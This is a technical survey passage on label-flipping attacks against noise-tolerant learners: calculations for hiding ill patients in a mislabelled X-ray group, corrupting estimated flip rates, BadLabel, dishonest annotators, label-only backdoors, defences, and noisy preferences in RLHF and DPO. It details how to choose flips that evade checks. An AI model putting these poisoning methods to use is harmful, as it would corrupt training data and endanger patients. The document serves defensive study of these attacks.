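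In general, turning a group of N records takes N(0.5 - ρ₊) or N(0.5 - ρ₋) extra flips without correction, depending on the class, and N(1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋)/2 with it, which is the average of the other two. Correction raises the number of flips needed to hide ill patients by 50% and lowers the number needed to cause false alarms by 25%. An attacker also needs fewer flips as the background noise rises. With both rates at 0.45, 13 flips would turn a group of 250.

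These flip counts assume that the attacker acts after the chance errors and flips only labels that are still correct. If the attacker acts first, for example by tampering with the reports from which software later extracts the labels, chance errors change some of the false labels back and weaken the attack. The table gives the number of flips that brings a group of 250 exactly to the cut.

| | Positives, attacker acts last | Negatives, attacker acts last | Positives, attacker acts first | Negatives, attacker acts first |
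|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50 | 100 | 83 | 167 |
| Correct T | 75 | 75 | 125 | 125 |

An attacker who acts before the background noise has to flip half of the group's labels to defeat the corrected learner, whatever the noise's flip rates, so the noise no longer helps the attacker.

Diochnos gives a worked example of the same kind of attack on a learner without correction. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the class depends only on the number of ones. For each number of ones, the learner in effect takes a majority vote among the labels of the strings with that number. The attacker picks enough of these numbers to cover a share ε of the inputs and flips just over half of the labels for each number picked. Flipping slightly more than ε/2 of all labels thus forces an error of at least ε. With strings of 10,000 digits and a very large sample, changing 5.5% of the labels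 is enough to cause an error of 10%.

The damage can be much greater if the attacker controls all the errors. With 2,000 flips and no chance errors, the attacker can put 1,500 flips on just under 2,500 positives, making slightly more than 60% of their labels wrong. The other 500 go on just under 1,250 negatives, making slightly more than 40% of those labels wrong. The overall flip rates are exactly 0.3 and 0.1, so the analyst's matrix is correct on average, but the corrected classifier is wrong on about 37.5% of the records. If the attacker had spread the same flips at random and every input determined its class, a flexible classifier with enough data would make almost no mistakes. The attack works only if the model can separate the chosen records from the rest, which is much harder to arrange for 3,750 records than for 250.

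### Corrupting the estimated flip rates

When the analyst has to estimate T from the recorded labels, the attacker can target that estimate. The anchor-point procedure of Patrini and colleagues is safe only if all inputs that certainly belong to a class have the same flip rate, so the attacker changes the flip rate in one region of those inputs.

Suppose 100 of the true positives form a pocket that the model can distinguish from the rest of the data. About 30 of them have a negative label by chance, and the attacker changes those 30 back to positive. Every label in the pocket is now correct, so its noisy posterior is 1 and the anchor-point procedure estimates ρ₊ as 0. Mixture proportion estimation has the same weakness. The pocket contains 2.5% of the recorded positives and none of the recorded negatives, so the smallest ratio of negative share to positive share is 0. That ratio is the maximal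 proportion of the recorded positive distribution in the recorded negative one, so this estimate of ρ₊ is also 0. The estimate of ρ₋ stays at 0.1 because it depends only on the maximal proportion in the other direction.

With assumed rates of 0 and 0.1, the learner's threshold on the noisy posterior moves from 0.4 to 0.55, which corresponds to a clean posterior of 0.75. Without correction, the threshold would correspond to a clean posterior of 0.667. The learner now classifies a patient with a 70% chance of pneumonia as healthy, although the attacker only changed wrong labels to correct ones. The table compares the possible pockets.

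| Pocket with no wrong labels | Labels changed | Estimated ρ₊ and ρ₋ | Cut on noisy posterior | Equivalent cut on clean posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 positives | 30 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 100 negatives | 10 | 0.3 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Both | 40 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

An attacker who wants the learner to miss positive cases would leave the negatives unchanged, because corrupting both noise-rate estimates only gives the same result as no correction.

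On its own, this attack changes predictions only for ambiguous inputs. If every input determines its class, a cut at 0.55 still separates noisy posteriors of 0.1 and 0.7. But the attack also makes it easier to get a group of positives classified as negative, which now happens when 45% of the group's labels are wrong instead of 60%. For a group of 1,000 positives, this halves the extra flips needed from 300 to 150. Including the 30 labels changed in the pocket, the attacker needs to change about 180.

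The estimate depends on an extreme value of the noisy posterior, so an attacker can lower it with a few flips that create a new extreme in one pocket of inputs. Raising it means changing labels everywhere the old extreme occurs. If all 5,000 true positives are certain, raising the estimated ρ₊ from 0.3 to 0.4 takes 500 extra flips, spread evenly. If only 600 are certain, the attacker can start with those, but the next-clearest inputs soon set the estimate. Suppose those inputs have a clean posterior of 0.9 and so a noisy one of 0.64. After 36 flips among the 600, the estimate reaches 0.36, and raising it further requires flips in the next group too. Raising the estimate therefore takes few flips only when the anchor set is small.

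The guarantee for malicious classification noise has a similar weak point, because the learner needs an upper bound on the noise rate. Diochnos gives a procedure that finds one for random noise. It guesses 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, draws a fresh sample for each guess, and stops when the best rule's disagreement rate is clearly below the guess. He proves that this works for random noise only. An adversary who leaves the first sample untouched would make the procedure stop at 1/4, even if the adversary could tamper with 40% of labels. The learner would then collect about a sixth of the records the theorem requires, and the adversary could start flipping labels in the training sample.

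### Percentiles, margins and counts

The weakness depends on how the estimator finds its extreme. The estimate comes from the slope at the end of the ROC curve, which is noisy even without an attacker. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) cites a method that reduces this noise by fitting a smooth curve. A smooth fit should also reduce the effect of a pocket, because the estimate then depends on the rest of the curve too.

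The table shows the results several methods would produce after the attacker changes the 30 labels, assuming the classifier has learned the noisy posterior and ranks the pocket first.

| How the method estimates ρ₊ | Estimate after 30 changes |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 |
| Slope of the ROC curve, with 95% limits on each point | 0.04 |
| Label frequency in a group of 1,000 top-scoring records | 0.285 |
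| Count of confidently assigned records | 0.294 |
| Score at the 97th percentile | 0.30 |

The percentile protects well against a small pocket. The 97th percentile of 10,000 scores is the 300th highest, so a pocket of 100 lies entirely above it. The attacker needs a pocket of more than 300 positives, which takes about 90 changed labels, and the estimate then drops abruptly to 0. An attacker who knows the percentile can calculate the required size.

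Confidence limits are only a partial defence. In the practical estimator of Blanchard and colleagues, about 80 of the pocket's records fall in the four fifths of the data used to build the ROC curve. Finding no recorded negatives among them is strong evidence of a low ratio, so the limits hardly raise the estimate. A pocket of 20 would lower the estimate only to about 0.23, with the attacker changing about six labels. The original version has margins so wide that a pocket with 2.5% of the recorded positives is far too small to matter, but those margins also make the estimate useless.

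Estimates based on averages give the best protection. In selective classification, half of the data supplies the group, so the pocket contributes about 50 of the 1,000 records and 15 changed labels. Each changed label moves the estimate by 0.001, or by 0.0002 if the estimate is a count over all the positives. An attacker would have to change hundreds or thousands of labels to shift such an estimate by 0.3. The kernel method gives intermediate protection. Its reconstruction of the negative class goes slightly below zero in the pocket as soon as it subtracts anything, but the pocket is small, so the result depends on the threshold for the slope.

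Four searches of the preprint literature found no published attack on an estimator of flip rates, transition matrices or class shares. The searches did not cover the general web, so such an attack may exist. The figures in the table are calculations, not measurements. Published attacks target the trained model. *BadLabel* (2023) traces them back to 2010, when Barreno and colleagues labelled harmless emails as spam. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that chosen flips can poison even learners trained to be robust. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes flipping labels at random from flipping a chosen subset, and describes the latter as the stronger attack.

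### Checking a sample of the labels

The two worlds are equivalent only in their recorded labels. An expert who examined a few of the portable X-rays, along with other evidence about the patients, would see that they show pneumonia, but the analyst has to know to check those X-rays.

Suppose experts check 500 random records, of which about 250 are truly positive. The attack has raised the share of these with a negative label from 0.30 to 0.33. That rise is about one standard error (0.029), so the analyst would see nothing unusual. Detecting it at three standard errors would take about 4,200 checked records, and the analyst would learn only that the average rate is higher than expected. If the attacker controls all the errors and keeps the average at 0.30, there is no rise to detect at any sample size.

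If the experts instead check 20 of the portable X-rays, they find about 18 negative labels, where chance errors at a flip rate of 0.3 would produce 6 on average. Chance errors would produce 18 or more about 4 times in 100 million.

The usual way of using a clean sample misses this difference. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) estimates T from a small clean set but still assumes that flips depend only on the class. For each class, it averages the network's probabilities for the recorded labels over the clean examples. The group's clean examples are averaged with the other positives, which gives 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67 and an estimated ρ₊ of 0.33. The corrected cut then moves from 0.40 to 0.385, but the group's noisy posterior is 0.1, so the group stays on the wrong side.

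Yet the random sample of 500 contains the evidence. About 12 of its records come from the portable machine, and about 11 of those have a negative label. Chance errors would produce 11 or more negative labels out of 12 only about once in 65,000 cases. An analyst who breaks the results down by machine would notice this immediately. An analyst who does not know that the machine matters could search through many possible groupings, but should expect one such result by chance after about 65,000 of them. The attacker's best choice is therefore a group that the model can recognise and that no field in the records describes.

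An attacker who flips only as many labels as needed is also harder to catch. A flip rate just above 0.6 is enough to make the learner misclassify the group, and it gives about 12 flips in 20 checked records instead of 18. Chance errors at a rate of 0.3 produce 12 or more flips in about one group in 200, so if the experts check 20 records in each of 20 groups of positives, there is a 10% chance that at least one untouched group reaches 12. Checking another 20 records from any suspicious group would usually show whether it was attacked, since an attacked group would again have about 12 flips and an untouched one about 6. These checks work only if the attacker cannot influence the experts' labels and the records are chosen after the attack is finished.

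## Experiments with chosen label flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to change can alter a model's predictions for a group of records with few flips, as in the portable X-ray calculation. Researchers have tested chosen flips since about 2010, first on simple models and later on neural networks. Most of these tests measure average accuracy after very many flips, rather than errors in a small group of patients.

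### Attacks on support vector machines

A support vector machine classifies an input by a weighted vote of the training records that resemble it. Most records get a weight of zero, so the outcome depends only on the *support vectors*, which lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. A few well-chosen label flips can therefore move the boundary a long way.

*BadLabel* credits Biggio and colleagues with the first label flips designed to attack support vector machines, in 2011. In 2012 Xiao and colleagues framed the choice of flips as an optimisation problem, which Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) describe in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* as two nested problems. The attacker looks for the most damaging set of flips within a budget, and to evaluate each set, the attacker must find the classifier the victim would train on it. There are about 10²⁷ ways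 to flip 20 labels out of 200, so attackers have to approximate the best set.

Biggio and colleagues also proposed a defence in 2011. For each pair of records, the training objective of a support vector machine multiplies their similarity by 1 if the labels agree and by -1 if they differ. The defence replaces these signs with their averages under random flips. If every label flips independently with probability μ, the average for two different records is (1 - 2μ)² times the original sign, which is 0.36 times at μ = 0.2. The term that pairs a record with itself does not change. The correction therefore penalizes a large weight on any one record relatively more, and the machine spreads its weight over more records.

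Chosen flips are neither independent nor equally likely. Suppose 90% of the labels are wrong for ill patients scanned on the portable machine and 30% are wrong for the other positives. With labels coded as ±1, the average product of the labels for one ill patient from each group is (1 - 1.8) × (1 - 0.6) = -0.32. Their labels usually differ although both patients are ill, and multiplying every pair's product by the same positive number cannot make this average positive. For two ill patients from the portable machine, the average is 0.64, so the attacked group looks more consistent than the defence expects.

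Bal and colleagues tested this defence on 2,000 artificial points with two features. They flipped the labels of points far from the boundary and set the assumed flip rate to the actual share of labels flipped. With 10% of the labels flipped, the corrected machine was 86.8% accurate at the end of training, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary one. With 25% flipped, the figures were 69.3% and 71.7%. The corrected machine was more accurate only at 15%, by 0.6 percentage points. On film reviews, it was never more accurate than the ordinary machine.

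### BadLabel

The BadLabel attack moves from these small models to neural networks with many classes. Its objective is to change a fixed share of the labels so that the average loss, over the classifiers that training might produce, is as high as possible. The attacker knows the true labels and uses them as follows:

1. Train a network on the clean labels for 120 passes over the data.
2. Keep a score for every image and class, starting at 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. After each pass, lower each score by 0.1 times the log loss the image would have with that label, then rescale the scores.
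3. After the last pass, find the lowest-scoring class of every image.
4. Sort the images by that lowest score and, starting from the bottom, change each label to the lowest-scoring class until the budget is used up.

Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and one in a million for "truck". In that pass, the cat score falls by 0.002 and the truck score by 1.4. An image with a class this implausible is usually easy for the network to classify, and the attack relabels it as the class that fits worst. In an illustration with three artificial classes, the flipped records lie far from the boundaries and close to one another.

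This position defeats sample selection, which depends on wrong labels having higher losses early in training. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped by BadLabel, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones after five passes, and later the two became nearly indistinguishable. This is probably because a cluster of typical cats, all labelled "truck", is as easy to learn as a real class. In the portable X-rays, too, the few correct labels had the highest losses.

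*BadLabel* reports tests of eleven noise-tolerant methods. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results as test accuracy in percent, taken at the training pass where it was highest. SOP gives each image its own adjustable term for label error, and Robust DivideMix is the paper's own defence.

| Method | 40% symmetric noise | 20% BadLabel | 40% BadLabel | 60% BadLabel | 80% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
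| Plain training | 79.9 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
| T-Revision | 86.8 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 36.0 | 14.9 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 84.8 | 58.4 | 28.4 | 6.9 |
| ProMix | 97.0 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 24.9 | 9.5 |
| SOP | 95.6 | 85.0 | 66.3 | 42.6 | 12.7 |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8 | 92.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 27.4 |

Under BadLabel, the accuracy of plain training stays within about three points of the share of correct labels, which is 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in the four columns. Under symmetric noise it is far higher than that share, at 79.9% with 60% correct labels and 43.0% with 20%. This suggests that the network learns BadLabel's flips as a rule about images and applies it to new ones, whereas random flips follow no such rule. With 80% BadLabel flips, DivideMix scores below the 10% expected from guessing.

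T-Revision, which adjusts an estimated transition matrix during training, scored almost 30 points lower under BadLabel than under symmetric noise at the same rate, and finished slightly behind plain training there. Peer loss, which needs no flip rates, fell from 87.1% to 55.8%. The eleven methods did not include forward or backward correction with the exact matrix, but the correct matrix did not help with the portable X-rays, so there is little reason to expect it to do better here.

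### How realistic the budget is

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attacker with a budget of 40% changes 20,000 labels. The attacker must know the true class of every image and be able to change any label, which might be possible for a labelling contractor but not for an outsider who controls a few annotators. The damage would also be easy to detect, because a buyer with a few hundred trusted test images would see an accuracy of 59% where comparable models reach 95%.

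However, the error rate alone would not reveal the attack. Clothing1M has nearly as many wrong labels without any attack, and a buyer who expects that many would not be alarmed to find them in a random check. The more worrying result is therefore that chosen flips do much more damage than random ones at the same error rate. The 20% column is closer to a plausible attack, and there the better methods lose about 10 points, while ProMix loses only 2.

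### The defence proposed with BadLabel

Robust DivideMix begins with a few passes of ordinary training. It then perturbs every recorded label once, in the direction that most increases its loss. Wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones before this step and have higher losses after it, so the algorithm can pick out a mostly correct subset. It then trains as DivideMix does. In later passes it sorts the images again only if the losses clearly form two groups, and otherwise keeps the previous split.

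The researchers observed the reversal but did not prove that it must happen. It may occur because the network is already more certain about the flipped clusters and gives some classes almost no probability there, so the probability of a disturbed label can fall further.

The gain at 40% and 60% flips is large, but the attack targets plain training, and an attacker who knew about the disturbance step could try to choose flips that survive it. The defence is also less accurate than DivideMix under some ordinary noise, scoring 61.6% against 82.0% at 80% symmetric noise and 86.9% against 94.2% when 40% of labels move to a similar class. The researchers write that their method was the most accurate at every flip rate, but in their tables ProMix leads on CIFAR-10 at 20% flips. On CIFAR-100 at 40% flips, the defence scored 46.6% and RoG, which fits a simple statistical classifier to a trained network's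 features, scored 58.6%.

By the equivalence argument for the X-rays, no learner can tell from the recorded data whether a consistently relabelled cluster is an attack or a real feature of the classes. Robust DivideMix does well here because typical cats do belong in the same class as the other cats. If a distinct group really had a different class from its neighbours, grouping it with them could remove correct labels.

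### Backdoors made with labels

A *backdoor* attack makes a model predict the class the attacker wants when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, but barely changes its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Usually the attacker puts the trigger into some training images. Bal and colleagues list Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2022) among those who have planted backdoors by poisoning labels.

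Such an attack matters for loss correction because it requires control of only the labels, which a dishonest annotator has. The experiments on noise-tolerant learners described here do not measure it. BadLabel reports accuracy on ordinary test images, Bal and colleagues restrict their defence to attacks without triggers, and Horváth and colleagues define the attacker's aim as lower test accuracy. A learner could therefore score well in all three and still contain a backdoor.

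### Dishonest annotators

Collecting several labels per record is a good remedy for random errors if the annotators err independently. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when some annotators work together. The annotators in this study give numbers, such as a score from -100 to 100 for the emotion in a text, rather than class labels. The paper cites earlier attacks on systems that collect class labels.

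A plain average treats all workers alike, so many systems use *truth discovery*, which estimates the answers and the workers' reliability together. One such method, CRH, repeats two steps. It computes each answer as a weighted average of the workers' values. It then sets each worker's weight to

ln(total squared distance of all workers from the answers / squared distance of this worker)

so that workers who are often close to the answers count for more. Suppose nine honest workers each have a squared distance of 100 and a tenth has 50. The total is 950, so the honest workers have a weight of ln 9.5 = 2.25 and the tenth has ln 19 = 2.94.

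An attacker's fake workers can gain that higher weight. Fang and colleagues' attacker alternates between computing the answers the system would give and moving the fake values in the direction that shifts the targeted answers most. Every fake value stays within the range that honest workers gave for the item. Where an answer is hard to shift, the fake workers agree with the majority, which raises their weight on the items where they lie. When 20% of workers were fake, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones. Fake workers who always gave the highest value did less damage, because that simpler attack ignores their weights.

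On a set of 700 texts with 38 workers and ten scores per text, 10% fake workers produced an average error of 93.69. This error is the squared distance between the answers before and after the attack, so the typical shift is its square root, about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale. That is a lot for four fake workers, who supplied about one score for each of the 60 targeted texts. The attacker in this version saw every honest score, and an attacker who saw only some of them did less damage.

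Fang and colleagues tested two defences. One sorts the workers on each item by the values they gave, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average in each group and uses the median of these averages. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the answers most, which requires knowing how many fake workers there are. Both reduced the error, the second by more. With 30% fake workers, the median defence still had a squared error of 14.57 on temperature forecasts, a shift of about 3.8 degrees.

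The same problem affects methods that estimate T(x) from several class labels per input, because annotators who coordinate their errors break the independence that those methods assume.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Several recent defences make no assumption about flip rates. FLORAL, the method of Bal and colleagues, lets a support vector machine practise on attacks during training. Each round has three steps:

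1. List the training records with the largest weights in the current classifier, up to twice the number to flip.
2. Choose half of them at random and flip their labels.
3. Move the classifier's weights a small step towards the best fit for these labels, and pass the new weights to the simulated attacker.

The random choice keeps the classifier from adapting only to one fixed attack. Each round flips between 1% and 25% of the labels, depending on the setting. If an attacker has already flipped some labels, some of the simulated flips reverse them, and Bal and colleagues found that this repaired 25 to 35% of the poisoned labels. They prove that training converges to an equilibrium between classifier and attacker if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. The proof does not limit how many errors the classifier makes.

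The table shows percent accuracy on clean test data at the end of training. For the film reviews, all the support vector machines use features from RoBERTa, a language model trained for the same task.

| Data and share of labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, none | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Artificial points, 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 85.5 |
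| Artificial points, 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Artificial points, 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| Artificial points, 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 |
| Film reviews, 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 (RoBERTa) |
| Film reviews, 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 (RoBERTa) |

On the artificial data, FLORAL scores up to 9 points higher than an ordinary support vector machine. On the film reviews, it beats RoBERTa by 9 points at 40% flips, but the ordinary support vector machine beats RoBERTa by almost as much. Most of that gain therefore comes from replacing the network's last layer with a support vector machine, and the simulated attacks add about half a point.

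FLORAL also assumes that the attacker flips influential records, since it trains only on such flips. Bal and colleagues argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to notice, but BadLabel does its damage with flips of that kind. These findings can both hold if the flips far from the boundary come in clusters, because a mislabelled record stands out when it is alone but not when it is in a cluster. The artificial data are a fair test of FLORAL in this respect, because their flips were chosen far from the boundary, unlike those it trains on. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may work less well against other kinds of attack.

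### Selecting records by rank

Horváth and colleagues use disagreement between models to choose training records. They train three small networks on the recorded labels for 20 passes and rank the records by loss under each network. A mislabelled record tends to rank near the top in all three, while a correctly labelled record near the decision boundary may be hard for one network and easy for another.

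They scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1 and build two scores from them. The first is the variance of a record's rank across the three networks, and the second is m(1 - m), where m is its average rank. A record with ranks of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 scores almost zero on the first and 0.02 on the second, while a record with ranks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.062 and 0.25. Records that are easy for all three networks also score low, so both scores favour informative records that are probably correct.

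The first score sets how often each record is drawn during training, and rarely drawn records get extra weight so that the average update stays the same. An analyst can use the second score to keep only part of the data. In the main test, the attacker trains a network on clean CIFAR-10 labels, finds the images that would change the network most during training, and gives each a random wrong label. Accuracy is in percent.

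| Share flipped | Random quarter of the images | Quarter with the largest errors | Quarter chosen by m(1 - m) | All images, plain training | All images, drawn by rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.8 | 46.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| 25% | 74.7 | 9.4 | 85.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |

The third column shows the drawback of a common rule that keeps the records with the largest errors because they seem the most informative. At 25% flips, 87% of the images it keeps are mislabelled, compared with 4% of those kept by m(1 - m). The quarter chosen by rank gave a better classifier than plain training on everything, partly because plain training eventually memorises the wrong labels. If one could stop plain training at its best pass, it would reach 81.6%, and the gain from drawing by rank variance would fall from 9.6 to 2.9 points. On clean data the method lowers accuracy by 1.2 points.

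The attacker may change any share of labels below one half before the three networks are trained, but the main claims hold only for loss-aligned corruption. Random wrong labels on hard images meet that condition, but BadLabel's flips do not, at least early in training. The rank scores might still filter out some of BadLabel's flips, because a record that is consistently easy scores as low as one that is consistently hard. Horváth and colleagues did not test BadLabel, though, so this is a guess.

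They tried one evasion, which was to flip the labels of images whose classification is least stable during training. Drawing by rank variance still reached 87.4%, against 76.2% for plain training. They say that an attacker who optimises against the three networks is untested. On the "worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N, the quarter chosen by m(1 - m) gave 66.8% and the quarter chosen by rank variance gave 71.4%, while an older method that tracks how firmly a network favours each label gave 76.9%.

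### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

FLORAL and rank-based selection have worked against particular attacks, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) use *randomised smoothing* to give a guarantee against every attack that changes up to a given number of labels. The learner makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability s, trains a classifier on every copy and takes a majority vote. The random flips largely hide a few label changes by an attacker, so the vote can change only slightly.

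With two classes, the size of the budget follows from comparing the copies with and without the attack. Changing r labels makes the two distributions of copies differ by r(1 - 2s) ln((1 - s)/s), measured in relative entropy. Lowering the winning class's share of the vote from v to one half requires a difference of at least -½ ln(4v(1 - v)). The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

r < -ln(4v(1 - v)) / [2(1 - 2s) ln((1 - s)/s)]

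This holds for any training method, and the attacker may know everything about it except the random flips.

| Flip probability s | Flips covered if 99% of the votes agree | Flips covered if 99.99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 48 |

More random flips hide more of the attacker's flips, but they also weaken the real signal and make a near-unanimous vote less likely. Suppose a simple learner predicts the majority label of the 250 portable X-rays, 75 of which were already mislabeled by chance before the attack. At s = 0.3, about 99.6% of the copies vote "positive", and the guarantee covers 6 flips. The attacker needs more than 50 to change this learner's prediction. The guarantee is much smaller because the formula has to hold for every learner, including ones whose predictions a few flipped labels could change.

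Each guarantee covers one prediction and a fixed number of flips anywhere in the training set. Six flips are 0.06% of the 10,000 records, compared with tens of percent in the BadLabel and FLORAL experiments. The guarantee is only that the attack does not change the prediction, which may be wrong even without the attack.

Training thousands of copies of a large network takes a lot of compute. A least-squares classifier needs much less, because its output is a weighted sum of the training labels and the effect of random flips can be calculated without retraining. This is the smoothed classifier that Bal and colleagues compare with FLORAL.

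## Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers also train language models on labels that people often get wrong. Once a model has learned to write text, annotators read a prompt with two answers and choose the one they think is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly without moving too far from the original model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

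Both methods solve a two-class problem in which the input is a prompt with two answers and the class indicates which answer is better. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, answer A beats answer B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where the *margin* t is A's score minus B's. In DPO, an answer's score is β ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training writes it, π₀ is the probability that the starting model does, and β is a constant the developers choose. Both methods minimise the log loss on the recorded choices, so an annotator who picks the worse answer by mistake supplies a flipped label.

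The order of the two answers in the data is arbitrary, and swapping them turns a positive label into a negative one. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats preference flips as symmetric noise. An annotator who tends to pick the answer on the left makes uneven errors, but these average out if the order on screen is random.

### How flips weaken a preference

Liang and colleagues cite measurements in which 20% to 40% of recorded preferences were wrong. They prove that if people prefer A to B 80% of the time and 20% of the recorded choices are flipped, DPO learns a preference of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. With the same flip rate, a 99% preference becomes 79%. The flips move every preference towards 50% but don't change which answer is preferred.

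The strength of a preference matters because it determines how much the language model changes. At β = 0.5, an 80% preference for A over B multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by 16, while a 68% preference multiplies them by only 4.5.

### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the unbiased loss estimator to this problem. With both flip rates equal to ε, the corrected loss for a recorded choice is

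[(1 - ε) × (loss for the choice as recorded) - ε × (loss for the opposite choice)] / (1 - 2ε)

With the log loss, the correction only adds a linear term. The robust DPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss minus εt/(1 - 2ε), where ε is the flip rate and t is the log-odds the model gives the recorded choice. The extra term adds a constant push of ε/(1 - 2ε) towards the recorded choice, which is 1/3 at ε = 0.2. For example, if response A is certainly better and the model prefers it with probability 80%, a correct label's push towards A rises from 0.20 to 0.53, and a flipped label's push towards the other response rises from 0.80 to 1.13. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the ordinary DPO pushes cancel, since 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.2 × 0.80. Robust DPO leaves a net push of 0.20 towards A, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels.

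However, the constant push never fades, and a comparison that occurs only once has no opposite label to balance it. The loss then has no lower limit, as in backward correction generally. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, does the reverse by smoothing the labels, mixing in some of the loss for the opposite choice. This weakens the push by ε and moves preferences further towards 50%.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible. With enough variety in the starting model's answers, the shortfall is at most of the order of

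√κ / (γβ(1 - 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of comparisons. κ is large if the starting model's answers cover some features poorly, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins the model can produce. Flips multiply the required number of comparisons by 1/(1 - 2ε)², the usual factor for symmetric noise. The bound covers models in which only the last layer changes. For a full neural network, the corresponding bound on the parameters includes a term that more data do not remove.

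The main experiment trained gpt2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier acted as the true reward, and the researchers kept only pairs with clearly different scores. They trained on 10,000 of these pairs after flipping 40% of the preferences at random. Robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean choices, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. With a separate reward model, the corrected loss scored 0.94 and the uncorrected one 0.78. The test suits the method because every comparison had a clear winner and every label was equally likely to flip.

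The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, where the noise rate is unknown. The researchers tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best agreement with held-out preferences. Assuming equal noise rates for both classes leaves the boundary between them at 50%, so this agreement is weak evidence of the true rate. The value 0.1 is better treated as a tuning setting than as an estimate. With Llama-2-7B as the language model and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%.

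### Two losses that do not need the exact rate

ROPO adds the sigmoid loss, a symmetric loss that does not require knowing the flip rate, to the DPO loss. In the main experiments, the sigmoid loss has 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. Used alone, the sigmoid loss would push the model toward complete certainty about every preference. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO loss partly because softer preferences may protect minority views.

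Liang and colleagues also discard the 20% of comparisons with the highest losses after each round of training. For each discarded prompt, the model writes new answers, and the method pairs them with the old ones, always treating the new answer as worse. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. The 20% is fixed in advance, and they acknowledge that it may be too high or too low for a given data set.

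Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss for both reward models and DPO:

-ln[(eᵗ + a) / (eᵗ + 1)], with a = ε/(1 - ε)

This is forward correction. The chance that the recorded choice is A equals (1 - ε) times the chance that A wins plus ε times the chance that B wins, which simplifies to (1 - ε)(eᵗ + a)/(eᵗ + 1). The factor 1 - ε only adds a constant to the loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss but rejected it as biased, because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because it is minimized at the same point as the clean loss. The corrected loss also has a smaller gradient when the model strongly disagrees with a recorded choice, so it puts less pressure on the model to fit flipped labels.

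Wang and colleagues do not estimate the flip rate either. They tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for a, and recommend 0.8, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%. They prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that one answer in every comparison is certainly better. The table shows what happens when the preference is 80% instead of certain, for a model that has unlimited data and can fit each comparison freely.

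| Loss | Assumed setting | Learned preference without flips | With 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | 80% | 68% |
| Conservative DPO | Rate of 20% | 68% | 61% |
| Robust DPO | Rate of 10% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Robust DPO | Rate of 20% | 100% | 80% |
| ROPO's loss | Sigmoid weight of 14 | 98% | 94% |
| Unbiased DPO | a = 0.25 (rate of 20%) | 100% | 80% |
| Unbiased DPO | a = 0.8 (rate of 44%) | 100% | 100% |

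At a = 0.8, the model treats any answer that wins more than 56% of its recorded comparisons as certain to win. This helps if most disagreement comes from carelessness, but it erases real differences of taste.

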